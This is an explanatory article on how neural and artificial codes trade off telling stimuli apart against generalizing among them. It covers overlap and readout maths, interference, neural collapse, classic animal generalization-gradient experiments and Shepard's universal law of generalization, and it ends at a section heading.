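# The trade-off between identifying stimuli and generalizing among them in learned representations

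## Telling stimuli apart and generalizing among them with one code

Brains and artificial neural networks face a trade-off between identifying stimuli and generalizing among them. Similar stimuli are easier to tell apart when each produces a distinct pattern of internal activity, but a learner can more easily apply what it knows about one stimulus to others when their patterns have much in common. Often the same patterns have to serve both purposes. Psychologists first studied this problem in conditioned animals, and researchers have since encountered it in work on sensory neurons, memory and machine learning.

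Shin (2026), in *The neural code of perceptual inference*, describes someone lost at night with no way of calling for help, who looks out for human shapes and may take any plausible outline for a person. If there are dangerous animals in the area, that person attends more to what distinguishes a human outline from an animal one. According to Shin, a neuroscientist, when two interpretations share a pattern of neural activity, the brain can either merge them into one category or split them into two.

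### Stimuli, codes and overlap

A stimulus space is a set of stimuli with a distance between any two of them. Color hues, for example, form a circle when arranged by similarity, from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. The angle between two hues serves as their distance.

Suppose a set of N units, either neurons or the artificial units of a network, responds to each hue. The list of their activity levels is the hue's representation, or code. This code is a vector, a point in an N-dimensional space with one axis per unit. As the hue moves around the circle, the point traces a closed loop.

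Overlap measures how similar two codes are. It is computed by multiplying each unit's activity under the first stimulus by its activity under the second, adding up these products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. This normalized dot product is 1 when the two patterns differ only in scale and 0 when they are orthogonal, as happens when no unit responds to both stimuli.

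How quickly overlap falls with distance depends on the units' tuning curves, which give each unit's average response to every hue. If many units have bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, and their preferred hues are evenly spaced around the circle, hues 30 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.37 and hues 90 degrees apart have almost none. With a standard deviation of 60 degrees, those overlaps rise to 0.94 and 0.58. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes the same contrast for the orientation of edges and calls the narrow code a "splitter" and the wide one a "lumper". In a splitter code, orientations 30 degrees apart can lie as far from each other as orientations 90 degrees apart, so the distance between two stimuli in the code is enough to tell them apart but hardly reflects how different they are.

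A similarity function describes how similarly a system treats two stimuli, depending on the distance between them. In the hue example, overlap can serve as this function. In people and animals, similarity often declines roughly exponentially with distance.

### Three tasks

Discrimination means responding differently to two given stimuli. Identification means picking out which stimulus of a set was shown. Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman define it as a task in which the observer has a distinct label for each of more than two stimuli. In a 1998 message to a mailing list on hearing research, Al Bregman explained why identification is so much harder. If the set has 100 stimuli and any two are physically present, a subject can compare them directly, so the size of the set is irrelevant. Naming one of the 100 when it appears alone is "incredibly difficult", even for a subject who can discriminate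 every pair.

Generalization means treating a new stimulus according to what the learner knows about similar ones. *Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a similarity task that differs from identification only in the probe. In both tasks, a model receives several stimuli and then a probe. In the identification task, the probe repeats one of those stimuli. In the similarity task, the probe can be any stimulus, and the correct choice is the earlier stimulus closest to it. The probability of choosing a stimulus is its similarity to the probe divided by the summed similarities of all the candidates, so one similarity function determines the scores on both tasks.

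Neuroscientists have measured discrimination more often than generalization. Shin points out that the usual statistics, such as a decoder's accuracy at classifying stimuli from neural activity, are higher when the stimuli have distinct codes. To test generalization, researchers train the decoder under one group of conditions and test it under another.

### Two stimuli and one readout

A small example shows why telling stimuli apart conflicts with generalizing among them. Stimuli A and B have codes a and b, both of length 1, with dot product s. A linear readout outputs a weighted sum of the units' activities, which for A is the dot product of a with the weight vector w. If several weight vectors meet the requirements on the readout, the example uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also the solution that gradient training from zero weights reaches.

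If the readout is trained on A alone, with a required output of +1, the smallest weight vector that works is w = a. Its output for B, which it was not trained on, is then the dot product of a and b, which is s. The readout therefore generalizes from A to B without any extra mechanism. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a network, changing the weights that carry the chimpanzee pattern changes the effect of every similar pattern. When s = 0, nothing carries over. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about single-layer models in which each input switches on its own unit. Such a model cannot transfer anything because its stimuli share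 no weights.

Now require +1 for A and −1 for B. The smallest solution is some combination of the two codes, w = pa + qb. The requirements become p + qs = 1 and ps + q = −1. Adding them gives q = −p, and substituting back gives p = 1/(1 − s), so

w = (a − b)/(1 − s).

As the codes grow more alike, their difference shrinks and the weights must grow to compensate. Large weights are harmless if the code is noiseless. The squared length of w is 2/(1 − s), so if each unit's activity carries independent noise of variance σ², the output has noise of variance 2σ²/(1 − s). The last column of the table gives the share of presentations on which the output has the wrong sign, for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3.

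| Overlap s | Output for B after training on A alone | Noise amplification, 2/(1 − s) | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 | 23% |

If A and B both require +1, the smallest readout is (a + b)/(1 + s) and the amplification is 2/(1 + s), which falls from 2 at s = 0 to about 1.05 at s = 0.9. So overlap helps when two stimuli require the same response and hurts when they require opposite ones. Every increase in s from 0 towards 1 improves generalization and worsens discrimination, so the outcomes form a Pareto front, a set in which neither goal can improve without a loss on the other.

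The amplification figure can also be read geometrically. The two codes are √(2 − 2s) apart, and dividing that distance by σ gives the gap between the two outputs in standard deviations of the output noise. Kriegeskorte and Wei state the general rule that if the noise is Gaussian, equal in all directions and the same for every stimulus, the standard measures of discriminability all rise with the distance between codes.

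Overlap between codes reduces identification accuracy more than discrimination accuracy. Suppose a decoder picks the stored code that has the largest dot product with the noisy one, σ is still 0.3, and there are 100 stimuli whose codes all overlap by 0.5. The decoder can tell any two of the stimuli apart 95% of the time, but it picks the right one from all 100 only about 45% of the time. With orthogonal codes, it would pick the right one from all 100 78% of the time.

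Overlap also matters during learning. If we train the readout on A until its output is +1, then on B alone until its output is −1, changing the weights as little as possible each time, the output for A becomes 1 − s − s². It stays at 1 when s = 0, drops to 0.25 at s = 0.5, and at s = 0.9 it is −0.71, which has the wrong sign. This is interference, which is damage to the learning or processing of one stimulus caused by code it shares with another. Alternating between A and B repairs the damage, but slowly when overlap is high. Each round multiplies the remaining error in the weights by s², so reducing it a hundredfold takes about four rounds at s = 0.5 and 22 at s = 0.9.

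Interference and useful transfer come from the same mechanism. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines both by the dot product of two examples' gradients, the directions in which each example pushes a network's weights. A positive product means that learning either example improves performance on the other, and a negative product means that it worsens it. For a linear readout with squared error, the product is proportional to the overlap s times the two current errors, so the required answers determine whether the effect is good or bad, while the overlap affects its size.

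In the two-stimulus example, if B's required output is t, training on A reduces the squared error on B by s(2t − s). Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived an expression of the same form for a linear network that learns two tasks in turn: u(2v − u), where u is the correlation between the tasks' input features and v is the correlation between their required outputs. A value of 1 means that after training on the first task the network needs no training on the second, and a negative value means that training on the first task made performance on the second worse. Training on the first task does harm when the inputs are similar but the required outputs are not. For example, u = 0.9 and v = 0.2 give −0.45, even though both correlations are positive. Exchanging the two correlations gives +0.32.

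Mice learning which stimulus predicts a reward may show a biological counterpart. *Distinct roles of cortical layer 5 subtypes in associative learning* (2026) reports that in one class of cortical neurons, most stimulus-responsive cells responded to both the rewarded and the unrewarded stimulus. The mice at first associated both stimuli with reward and only later told them apart. In the paper's model, the shared responses partly account for the early stage, but this causal link is a hypothesis.

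### Where the example can give way

The example assumes noise, a linear readout, one code shared by both tasks, and a single number s that describes how the stimuli are related. Relaxing any of these assumptions may ease the conflict.

Without noise, any overlap s below 1 permits perfect discrimination, even s = 0.99. Nurisso and colleagues note that, in their own pair of tasks, a steeper decline in similarity likewise improves both scores if the decline is exponential and the system computes similarity with unlimited precision. The conflict appears once the system can no longer register differences among small similarities, and for that case they derive an exact trade-off curve. The direction of the noise matters as well as its amount. *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (2026) gives the general expression for a linear readout, in which the noise variance depends on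 the covariance between units along the weight vector. In the two-stimulus example, fluctuations along a + b cancel out of the discriminating readout, while fluctuations along a − b affect it in full.

A nonlinear readout can help with generalization, but not with separating A from B, because under the Gaussian noise assumed here no readout separates them better than the best linear one. A threshold of 0.2 turns an output of 0.3 into a full response, so an overlap of 0.3 could be enough for generalization, whereas a linear readout would need an overlap near 1. The noise must then be small compared with the 0.1 gap between the output and the threshold.

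The third assumption fails if the learner has two codes, one with high overlap and one with low, and uses each where it works better. Hinton and colleagues describe how to get much the same effect within a single pattern. One group of units has the same activity for all apes and represents the type, while a second group has different activity for each kind of ape. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the weights from both groups. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the change to the weights from the first group, and the fact stays linked only to the second group's pattern for chimpanzees.

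The only conflict that remains in a split code is that its two parts compete for limited activity. If the type part accounts for a share s of the squared length, a readout that gives +1 to every ape amplifies noise by 1/s, and one that separates two apes amplifies it by 2/(1 − s). At s = 0.5, these figures are 2 and 4. They fall to 1 and 2 if each part has the full length of 1, but this takes more activity.

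Stimuli usually differ in several ways at once, and a code can align some of those differences while keeping others apart. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) examines neurons that respond to the value of an offer on the left or on the right. The directions in which activity varies with value on the two sides are neither parallel nor perpendicular. The paper argues that this partial alignment lets a readout generalize "high value" from one side to the other while still tracking which side the value belongs to.

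### Individuals and classes

"Discriminating" can mean separating individual stimuli or separating classes of them, and these place different requirements on a code. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) takes the first to its limit by treating every training image as its own class. It trains a network to tell each image from all the others, comparing unit-length codes by their dot products, so the training objective favors codes that are far apart for every pair of images.

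Training on class labels tends to produce a different arrangement, called neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes how the codes of each class gather around a single mean, while the means of different classes spread as far apart as possible. In the two-stimulus example, s approaches 1 for two members of one class and falls slightly below 0 for members of different classes. This makes it easy to separate the classes and to generalize to a new member of a known class, but nearly impossible to separate two members of one class, since 2/(1 − s) grows without limit. According to the paper, this compression may also discard features the network would need to generalize beyond the classes it was trained on.

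Classification does not require full collapse. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that members of a class need to be close only along the directions that matter to the decision, and may vary freely along others. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports such an arrangement in a model trained on images of organisms, where variation within a species persists in directions orthogonal to the differences between species. A readout can therefore ignore that variation when classifying species and use it when comparing specimens.

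Recognizing even one stimulus requires some generalization, because its code varies from one encounter to the next. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a 2024 review of smell and memory in flies, considers what would happen if each odor activated just one of the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells that encode odors. The codes would not overlap, but the fly would miss an odor whenever its one cell failed to respond. Telling stimuli apart also does not always require keeping more detail about them. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (2025) trained neural networks to compress images and found that the more information the compression discarded, the more easily people told those images from similar lures in a memory test.

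A learner may also need both a rule for a class and a separate fact about one of its members. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) tests this with photographs in ten classes, some of them given random labels that the network can only memorize. With a fixed, random representation, the linear readout that did best on new images failed to reproduce a substantial fraction of the random labels. A two-layer network that learned its representation did better on both new images and random labels, but the trade-off remained. The experiments show that training can make both kinds of information available to one linear readout. They do not establish how training does this, or whether greater depth is what helps in the four-layer network that was also tested.

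## Generalization gradients and the exponential law of similarity, 1927 to 1987

Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at a sound by following it with food, and found that they salivated at other sounds too. They salivated more the closer a sound was to the original, for example in pitch (Hong, 2024, *Universal law of generalization (1)*). A graph of response strength against the difference between the test stimulus and the training stimulus is called a generalization gradient. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, which appeared in English in 1927, Pavlov attributed the gradient to excitation that spreads across the cortex from the point the trained stimulus activates.

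In one experiment from the same laboratory, a dog received food after a circle but not after an ellipse, and the experimenter gradually made the ellipse rounder. When the ratio of its axes reached 9 to 8, the dog could barely tell it from the circle. Over three more weeks of training, the dog's discrimination got worse, and it could no longer distinguish the circle even from flatter ellipses that it had told apart from it before. The loss resembles interference, although Pavlov attributed it to a clash between excitation and inhibition in the cortex.

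### Whether generalization is a failure to discriminate

In 1946 the psychologists Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade rejected Pavlov's account and argued that an animal responds to a new stimulus because it has not noticed how that stimulus differs from the old one, or has not learned that the difference matters. On this view, a dimension such as pitch does not affect behavior until the animal has compared stimuli along it. If they were right, the trade-off would be true by definition, since generalization would just be poor discrimination.

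Their view implies that gradients should be wide wherever an animal discriminates badly. Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish tested this in 1956 with pigeons. They trained four groups to peck a disc for food, with the disc lit at 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometers, one wavelength per group. Food came at unpredictable intervals averaging a minute, so the birds kept pecking long after the food stopped. The test gave no food and showed 11 wavelengths for 30 seconds each, repeating the set 12 times in random orders. The birds pecked most at or near the training wavelength, and very little at wavelengths 40 nanometers away.

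The four gradients had much the same width, even though pigeons distinguish wavelengths better in some parts of the spectrum than in others. This counted against Lashley and Wade, whose account implied that the widths should differ, though the comparison relied on measurements of pigeon color discrimination from 1933. The pigeons also produced a gradient without any training to tell wavelengths apart. A defender of Lashley and Wade could reply that the birds had seen many colors before the experiment. In a 1962 study that supported this reply, Neil Peterson found flat gradients in ducklings raised in light of a single wavelength. But in later experiments, chicks and quail raised the same way had ordinary gradients.

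Experiments with sounds gave Lashley and Wade more support. In 1960 Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison trained pigeons to peck for food while a 1,000 Hz tone played. Some birds heard the tone throughout training, and later pecked about equally during test tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz. Other birds also had silent periods in which pecking brought no food, and their gradient peaked sharply at 1,000 Hz. The silent periods taught these birds that the tone mattered, but taught them nothing about other pitches. The first group's flat gradient is therefore poor evidence that 300 and 3,500 Hz have similar codes in a pigeon's brain. How far an animal generalizes depends both on how much its codes overlap and on what it has learned to treat as relevant.

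### Sharper and shifted gradients

Training with two similar stimuli narrows the gradient further. When Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pecking during a 1,000 Hz tone but not during a 950 Hz tone, they found a steeper gradient than after training with tone and silence.

The peak of the gradient can also move. Harley Hanson (1959) rewarded pigeons for pecking at 550 nanometers and withheld food at a second wavelength, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers depending on the group. In the test, the birds pecked most at a wavelength shorter than 550 nanometers, away from the unrewarded one, and the shift was larger when the two training wavelengths were closer together. At the new peak, near 540 nanometers, they pecked more than control birds did at 550, although they had never received food for pecking there.

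Kenneth Spence had given a possible explanation in 1937. He proposed that reward creates a gradient of excitation around one stimulus, non-reward creates a gradient of inhibition around the other, and the animal responds according to the difference. The two-stimulus readout w = (a − b)/(1 − s) has the same structure. If hues are coded by tuning curves with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, and the readout must give +1 for one hue and −1 for another 30 degrees away, its largest output is 1.16, for a hue about 8 degrees from the positive one, on the side away from the negative one. In this calculation, discrimination training changes how the learner treats stimuli it has never seen without changing the code.

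People sometimes replace such a gradient with a rule. In experiments by Livesey and McLaren (2009), participants at first showed a shifted peak, but later in the test their responses rose steadily along the dimension. The early peak shift tended to occur when participants could not say how the training stimuli differed. Livesey and McLaren infer that participants moved from generalizing by physical similarity to applying a rule they could put into words.

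### Shared elements

Bush and Mosteller (1951), in *A Model for Stimulus Generalization and Discrimination*, described stimuli as sets of elements and derived an index of similarity from the elements two sets share. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* illustrates the general idea with a pigeon trained to peck at the letter R. The pigeon might also peck at P, which shares a vertical line and a half-oval with R, but less or not at all at V, which shares only a slanting line.

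Suppose stimuli A and B are equally large sets of elements that share a fraction η of their elements, and that each element becomes attached to the response independently of the others. If an animal with no initial tendency to respond learns to respond to A every time, it responds to B with probability η. If the experimenter then presents both equally often and rewards responses only to A, the elements found only in A end up attached to the response and those found only in B end up detached. The shared elements are rewarded half the time, so each ends up attached with probability about one half. The animal therefore responds to A with probability 1 − η/2 and to B with probability η/2. These probabilities are 75% and 25% at η = 0.5, and 55% and 45% at η = 0.9, however long training lasts.

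Animals often do much better than this ceiling allows with stimuli that clearly have a lot in common. Frank Restle proposed in 1955 that animals learn to disregard the shared elements. Another solution is to change the learning rule, which is the source of the ceiling in the independent-elements calculation. Under error-driven learning, each element's weight changes according to how wrong the animal's total expectation was. B's own elements can then acquire negative weights that cancel the contribution of the shared ones, so only noise and training time limit discrimination, as with the two-stimulus readout. In *Error-Driven Learning in Visual Categorization and Object Recognition*, Soto and Wasserman (2010) combined shared elements with such a rule and accounted for many findings on how animals sort photographs into categories.

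### Recovering psychological distance from errors

Set models do not specify how quickly similarity declines with distance. Gradients from different experiments seemed to follow no general rule, because their shapes varied with the species, the sense and the stimuli. Some rose again at large distances. For example, two tones an octave apart can seem more alike than two that are slightly closer together, and red and violet resemble each other although they lie at opposite ends of the spectrum.

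Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Stanford, attributed the variation to the physical scales on the horizontal axis. Wavelength and frequency need not correspond to how different two stimuli are for the animal, so Shepard estimated psychological distances from behavior. In an identification experiment with n stimuli, the experimenter records how often people give each stimulus each of the n names. If p_ij is the probability that stimulus i receives the name of stimulus j, the measure of generalization between them is

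g_ij = √(p_ij p_ji / (p_ii p_jj)).

For example, if i receives j's name on 10% of trials and its own on 80%, and j receives i's name on 20% and its own on 70%, then g is 0.19. Taking ratios removes a general preference for one name over another, provided the preference multiplies that name's chances by the same factor for every stimulus. The measure still rests on a theory of how people choose among responses. *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis* (Corter, 1987) raised a related problem. Other researchers had concluded from letter- and digit-identification studies that crowding in the stimulus space alters similarity, but those studies had not manipulated crowding directly.

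The next step, nonmetric multidimensional scaling, places the n stimuli as points in a space with few dimensions and moves them until pairs with higher g are closer together. It uses only the rank order of the g values, so it does not assume any particular curve. The order is still informative because twenty stimuli form 190 pairs, and only a narrow range of arrangements in two dimensions puts all 190 distances in the right order.

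With the points in place, Shepard plotted g against distance. In every data set, g fell steeply at first and then flattened, roughly exponentially. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The generalized universal law of generalization*, list speech sounds, circle sizes and hues among the data that fit, including Guttman and Kalish's pigeon data, and add a later study of honeybees generalizing between places. Confusions among Morse code signals gave a similar curve under a scaling method that assumed only that distances satisfy the basic rules of a metric.

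### Deriving the exponential

Shepard's 1987 explanation starts with an animal that has found one object to be edible, for example, and then meets another that looks somewhat different. The first object belongs to a natural kind whose members occupy a region of psychological space, called the consequential region. The animal does not know the region's boundaries, so it has to estimate the probability that a region containing the first object also contains the second. Because the animal may see that the two objects differ and still generalize, Shepard called generalization "a cognitive act, not merely a failure of sensory discrimination".

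In one dimension the region is an interval of some length s. If it contains the first stimulus, at position 0, and all such placements are equally likely, its left end lies anywhere between −s and 0. It also covers a second stimulus at distance d if its left end lies above d − s, which has probability 1 − d/s when s is greater than d and 0 otherwise. The animal does not know s, so it averages over the possible sizes, weighted by their density p(s):

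g(d) = ∫ p(s)(1 − d/s) ds, for s from d to infinity.

Differentiating twice gives g″(d) = p(d)/d. A density is never negative, so the curve can never bend downward, whatever sizes the animal expects.

An exact exponential requires a particular density. With nothing known about the region except its average size, the density with maximum entropy, the one that adds no further information, is m·exp(−ms). A large region is more likely than a small one to contain a given point, in proportion to its size. Finding that the region contains the first stimulus therefore multiplies the density by s, and after rescaling it becomes p(s) = m²s·exp(−ms), with a mean of 2/m. Then

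g(d) = ∫ m²(s − d)·exp(−ms) ds, for s from d to infinity.

Substituting u = s − d takes a factor of exp(−md) outside the integral. The remaining integral, of m²u·exp(−mu) from 0 to infinity, equals 1. So g(d) = exp(−md), and similarity falls as exp(−2d/μ), where μ is the mean size.

Other densities give somewhat different curves. The table compares generalization at three distances, expressed as multiples of the mean region size.

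| Sizes the animal expects | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density m²s·exp(−ms) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Any size from 0 to twice the mean, equally likely | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| One fixed size | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Two very different broad probability densities for the size of a natural kind give almost the same generalization gradient, while complete certainty about the size gives a straight line. In all three cases, the animal's expectations about size determine how far it generalizes. Mathematically, it can do so without losing any ability to discriminate.

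A brain or a network still needs some code to carry out the inference, and Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, used one in which the representations of different tones overlapped. Twenty input units stood for twenty tones along a scale. Each activated a cone of hidden units, and units at higher levels responded to wider ranges of tones, but more weakly. Rewarding a response to one tone strengthened the connections from every unit in its cone. A second tone then produced the response through the units that the two cones shared. After training on tone 10, the response fell exponentially with distance from that tone. Presenting tone 9 without reward made the response drop sharply at tone 9.

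The same simulations included a slower kind of learning that changed the code itself. Shepard and Kannappan trained ten responses in turn, for 400 rounds each, always rewarding tones 10 to 14 and never the others. They then trained a new response on tone 10 alone. Its gradient dropped more steeply at the old category boundaries, so the repeated discrimination had reduced generalization across those boundaries even for a new response. The network classified tones less well when rewarded tones were scattered among unrewarded ones, because generalization between neighbors slowed learning.

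Gluck (1991), in *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning*, obtained an approximately exponential gradient from a network whose units represent single features and pairs of features. If two stimuli have ten features each and share five, they have half their features in common but only 10 of 45 pairs. Overlap in single features falls linearly as more features change, and adding pairs makes the total overlap fall faster at first and more slowly later.

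Shepard's theory also predicts how differences combine when stimuli vary in more than one way. Lightness and saturation are hard to attend to separately, and their differences combine by the Euclidean formula, √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²). Size and orientation are easy to attend to separately, and their differences add, as distances do along a grid of city streets. Shepard derived the additive rule by assuming that the animal can infer nothing about a region's extent along one dimension from its extent along the other.

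### Changing similarity by attention

In *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship*, Nosofsky (1986) tested whether a person's errors in naming individual stimuli predict how that person sorts them into categories, as they would if one similarity function governed every task. The stimuli were 16 semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a radial line. Nosofsky estimated the psychological distances between them from the naming errors, then used those distances to predict how participants would sort the semicircles into two categories under four different schemes.

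The model assumes that people store every example they have seen, and choose a category in proportion to the summed similarity of the new stimulus to that category's examples. For stimuli with two separable dimensions and an exponential gradient, similarity is

exp(−c[wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂]),

where c is overall sensitivity and w is the share of attention on the first dimension. The stored examples stay the same from task to task, while w may change.

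Suppose four stimuli combine two sizes with two angles, with a difference of 1 on each dimension and c = 2. Someone who divides attention equally between size and angle sorts the stimuli by size correctly 73% of the time and names the individual stimulus correctly 53% of the time. If all attention shifts to size, sorting rises to 88% and naming falls to 44%, because stimuli that differ only in angle now count as identical. The person also generalizes completely to new angles. Nothing in memory has to change, and moving attention back restores the earlier scores.

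The loss in this example occurs because total attention is fixed. If c rises to 4 and attention stays equally divided, sorting again reaches 88% and naming reaches 78%. The model describes how attention divides sensitivity between dimensions, but not what limits the total.

Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, again accurately predicted performance on four sorting tasks from naming errors on 16 stimuli. The predictions worked only if similarities changed between naming and sorting, and the results gave some support to the idea that people divide their attention in the way that best suits the categories.

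The evidence for attention weights is behavioral and does not show what attention does to the underlying code. The 1986 model stretches psychological space along the attended dimension without giving a mechanism. Nosofsky (1988), in *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, considered another possibility, that each stimulus produces a cloud of slightly different internal states and attention narrows the cloud along the relevant dimension. This would also explain how someone could attend to a single stimulus, because narrowing its cloud would not change the distances among its neighbors, as stretching the space around it would.

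These experiments also produced the best-known exception to Shepard's law, because a Gaussian gradient, exp(−d²), fitted Nosofsky's data better than an exponential. The difference matters most for stimuli that are close together. At a distance of 0.1, an exponential, exp(−d), has fallen to 0.90, while the Gaussian is at 0.99. Shepard replied that the stimuli were so alike that participants confused them perceptually, so their errors reflected noise in perception and memory rather than a judgment that two clearly different things belong together. In 1988, Daniel Ennis showed mathematically that if each stimulus produces a Gaussian distribution of internal states, and similarity between any two states is exponential, noise dominates when the distributions overlap heavily. Nosofsky thought the proposal promising but still untested.

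Peak shift fits this account. If Spence's two gradients are exponentials of the same width, subtracting one from the other leaves the peak at the rewarded stimulus. The peak moves only if the gradients are rounded at the top. Hanson's wavelengths were close together, so noise could have rounded the gradients in his experiment.

### Other explanations of the law

Shepard's theory dealt with generalization from one example to one new stimulus. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it to several examples. If a learner takes the examples to be random draws from the consequential region, each new example makes small regions more probable, because a large region would probably have produced more widely scattered examples. If the examples span a range r and the learner initially regards all scales of region as equally likely, a stimulus at distance d outside the range belongs to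 the region with probability (1 + d/r)^−(n−1), where n is the number of examples. When d equals r, this probability is 1/2 after two examples and 1/8 after four. More examples therefore narrow generalization without requiring any change in the code for a single stimulus.

Chater and Vitányi removed the assumption that stimuli are points in a space with a few dimensions, an assumption that seems unlikely to hold for sentences or faces. They measured distance by the length of the shortest computer program that turns one representation into the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, but close by this measure, because a short program can swap black and white. They proved that the exponential law holds for randomly chosen items with probability approaching 1, provided the confusion probabilities are computable. No computer can calculate the distance in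 general, so the theorem is hard to apply to any particular set of stimuli.

A third derivation, by Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, bears most directly on the trade-off. Sims treats perception as a channel that can transmit only a limited amount of information about a stimulus x, and whose output is a perceived stimulus y. Mistaking x for y has a cost L(x, y). Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the channel with the lowest average cost for a given amount of information:

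p(y|x) = p(y)·exp(sL(x, y)) / Z(x),

where s is negative and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Put these probabilities into Shepard's measure, and the factors p and Z cancel. If mistakes cost the same in both directions and correct perception costs nothing, what is left is exp(sL(x, y)). Generalization falls exponentially with the cost of confusing two stimuli.

The slope s is also the slope of the curve relating transmitted information to the lowest achievable distortion. A channel with more capacity has a steeper gradient, so it confuses fewer stimuli and generalizes over a shorter range. Sims tested this with data from a 1955 experiment in which people identified spoken consonants through six levels of noise. Sims predicted the steepness of the gradient at each level from the estimated information rate, without fitting more parameters, and the data followed the predictions closely.

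Sims also fitted nine sets of identification data, ranging from tastes to musical timbres, with very small errors. These fits are weaker evidence than the consonant result, because Sims estimated the costs from the same identification errors that the model was used to explain. Two other tests avoid part of this problem. In a loudness experiment, the inferred costs were asymmetric when overestimates were penalized more than underestimates, and symmetric when the penalties were equal. For the image format JPEG, the cost function can be read from the algorithm, and confusions between original and compressed pixel values again gave an exponential gradient.

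One objection is that Sims equates generalization with confusion, which Shepard carefully separated. A bird that avoids a second poisonous butterfly may clearly see that this butterfly differs from the first. Limited capacity explains why the bird might confuse the two, but does not by itself explain why it should treat them alike when it can tell them apart. The formula is also very flexible. If loss grows with the square of distance, it yields Nosofsky's Gaussian, so the exponential and Gaussian gradients differ only in the loss they assume.

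Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, derived the exponential curve from even fewer assumptions. The curve has to be exponential if adding a constant to every distance on the perceptual scale only multiplies all similarities by a common factor. Because so many derivations lead to the same curve, an exponential gradient cannot show which mechanism produced it. Predictions about when its slope should change are more informative.

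### Photographs and artificial networks

Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They analyzed 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were. They also collected 390,819 judgments from 2,406 people, who learned that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it too. These likelihood ratings come closer to generalization in Shepard's sense, since nobody was likely to mistake one animal for another.

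Marjieh and colleagues scaled each set of judgments into four dimensions, then compared the fit of an exponential with that of a straight line. For similarity ratings, the exponential explained 85% of the variance for animals, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables, compared with 78%, 44% and 51% for the line. For the enzyme judgments, the exponential explained only about two percentage points more than the line in each category. A quadratic curve fit nearly as well as the exponential in both tasks. The data therefore support a curve that flattens with distance more strongly than they support an exact exponential.

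Similarity judgments also predicted generalization imperfectly, with correlations of 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. The fitted curves for enzyme judgments leveled off above zero, at 0.15, 0.28 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. People extended the property to some degree even to the least similar items, perhaps because they still belonged to the same category. This floor differs from the limit studied by Nurisso and colleagues, in which a system stops registering differences in similarity beyond a certain distance.

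Researchers can examine the representations in artificial networks directly. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, trained the image classifier AlexNet on about 3,000 pictures of clearly visible and camouflaged animals in 15 classes. They plotted how strongly each picture activated its class unit against the picture's distance from the center of the class. When they used the average position as the center, activation rose with distance for some pictures and fell for others. Activation fell consistently only after they searched for a center that would make it fall, so the agreement with Shepard's law is weak evidence for the law.

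Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, applied Sims's method to people and 18 vision models. The people and models sorted images into 16 categories under 12 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and reduced contrast. Caglar and colleagues inferred the penalty for each confusion from the errors and fitted an exponential to the gradient. The typical deviation from the exponential was 0.008 for people, 0.031 for standard convolutional networks, 0.043 for networks restricted to local features and 0.047 for vision transformers. Networks trained on many kinds of noise came closer to an exponential than people did, at 0.004. Classifying well therefore does not guarantee that a system follows the law closely, and training affects how closely it does.

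Systems with equal accuracy could also have different gradients. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, was about as accurate as people under the same distortions, but its trade-off between information and error was steeper, and its performance fell more abruptly as the available information decreased. Training on distorted images brought networks closer to the human trade-off but lowered their accuracy. In all the models, the costs that Caglar and colleagues inferred from errors correlated with how far apart the network's internal codes were, so the pattern of confusions carries information about how much the codes overlap.

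## How broadly each unit should respond, 1981 to 1999

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton showed that units that respond broadly can locate a stimulus more accurately than the same number of narrow ones. Broad units increase the overlap between representations, which should help a system generalize, but they do not necessarily make it worse at telling similar stimuli apart. In the 1990s, neuroscientists also found that the best width for noisy neurons depends on the number of ways in which the stimuli vary.

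### Locating a point with large zones

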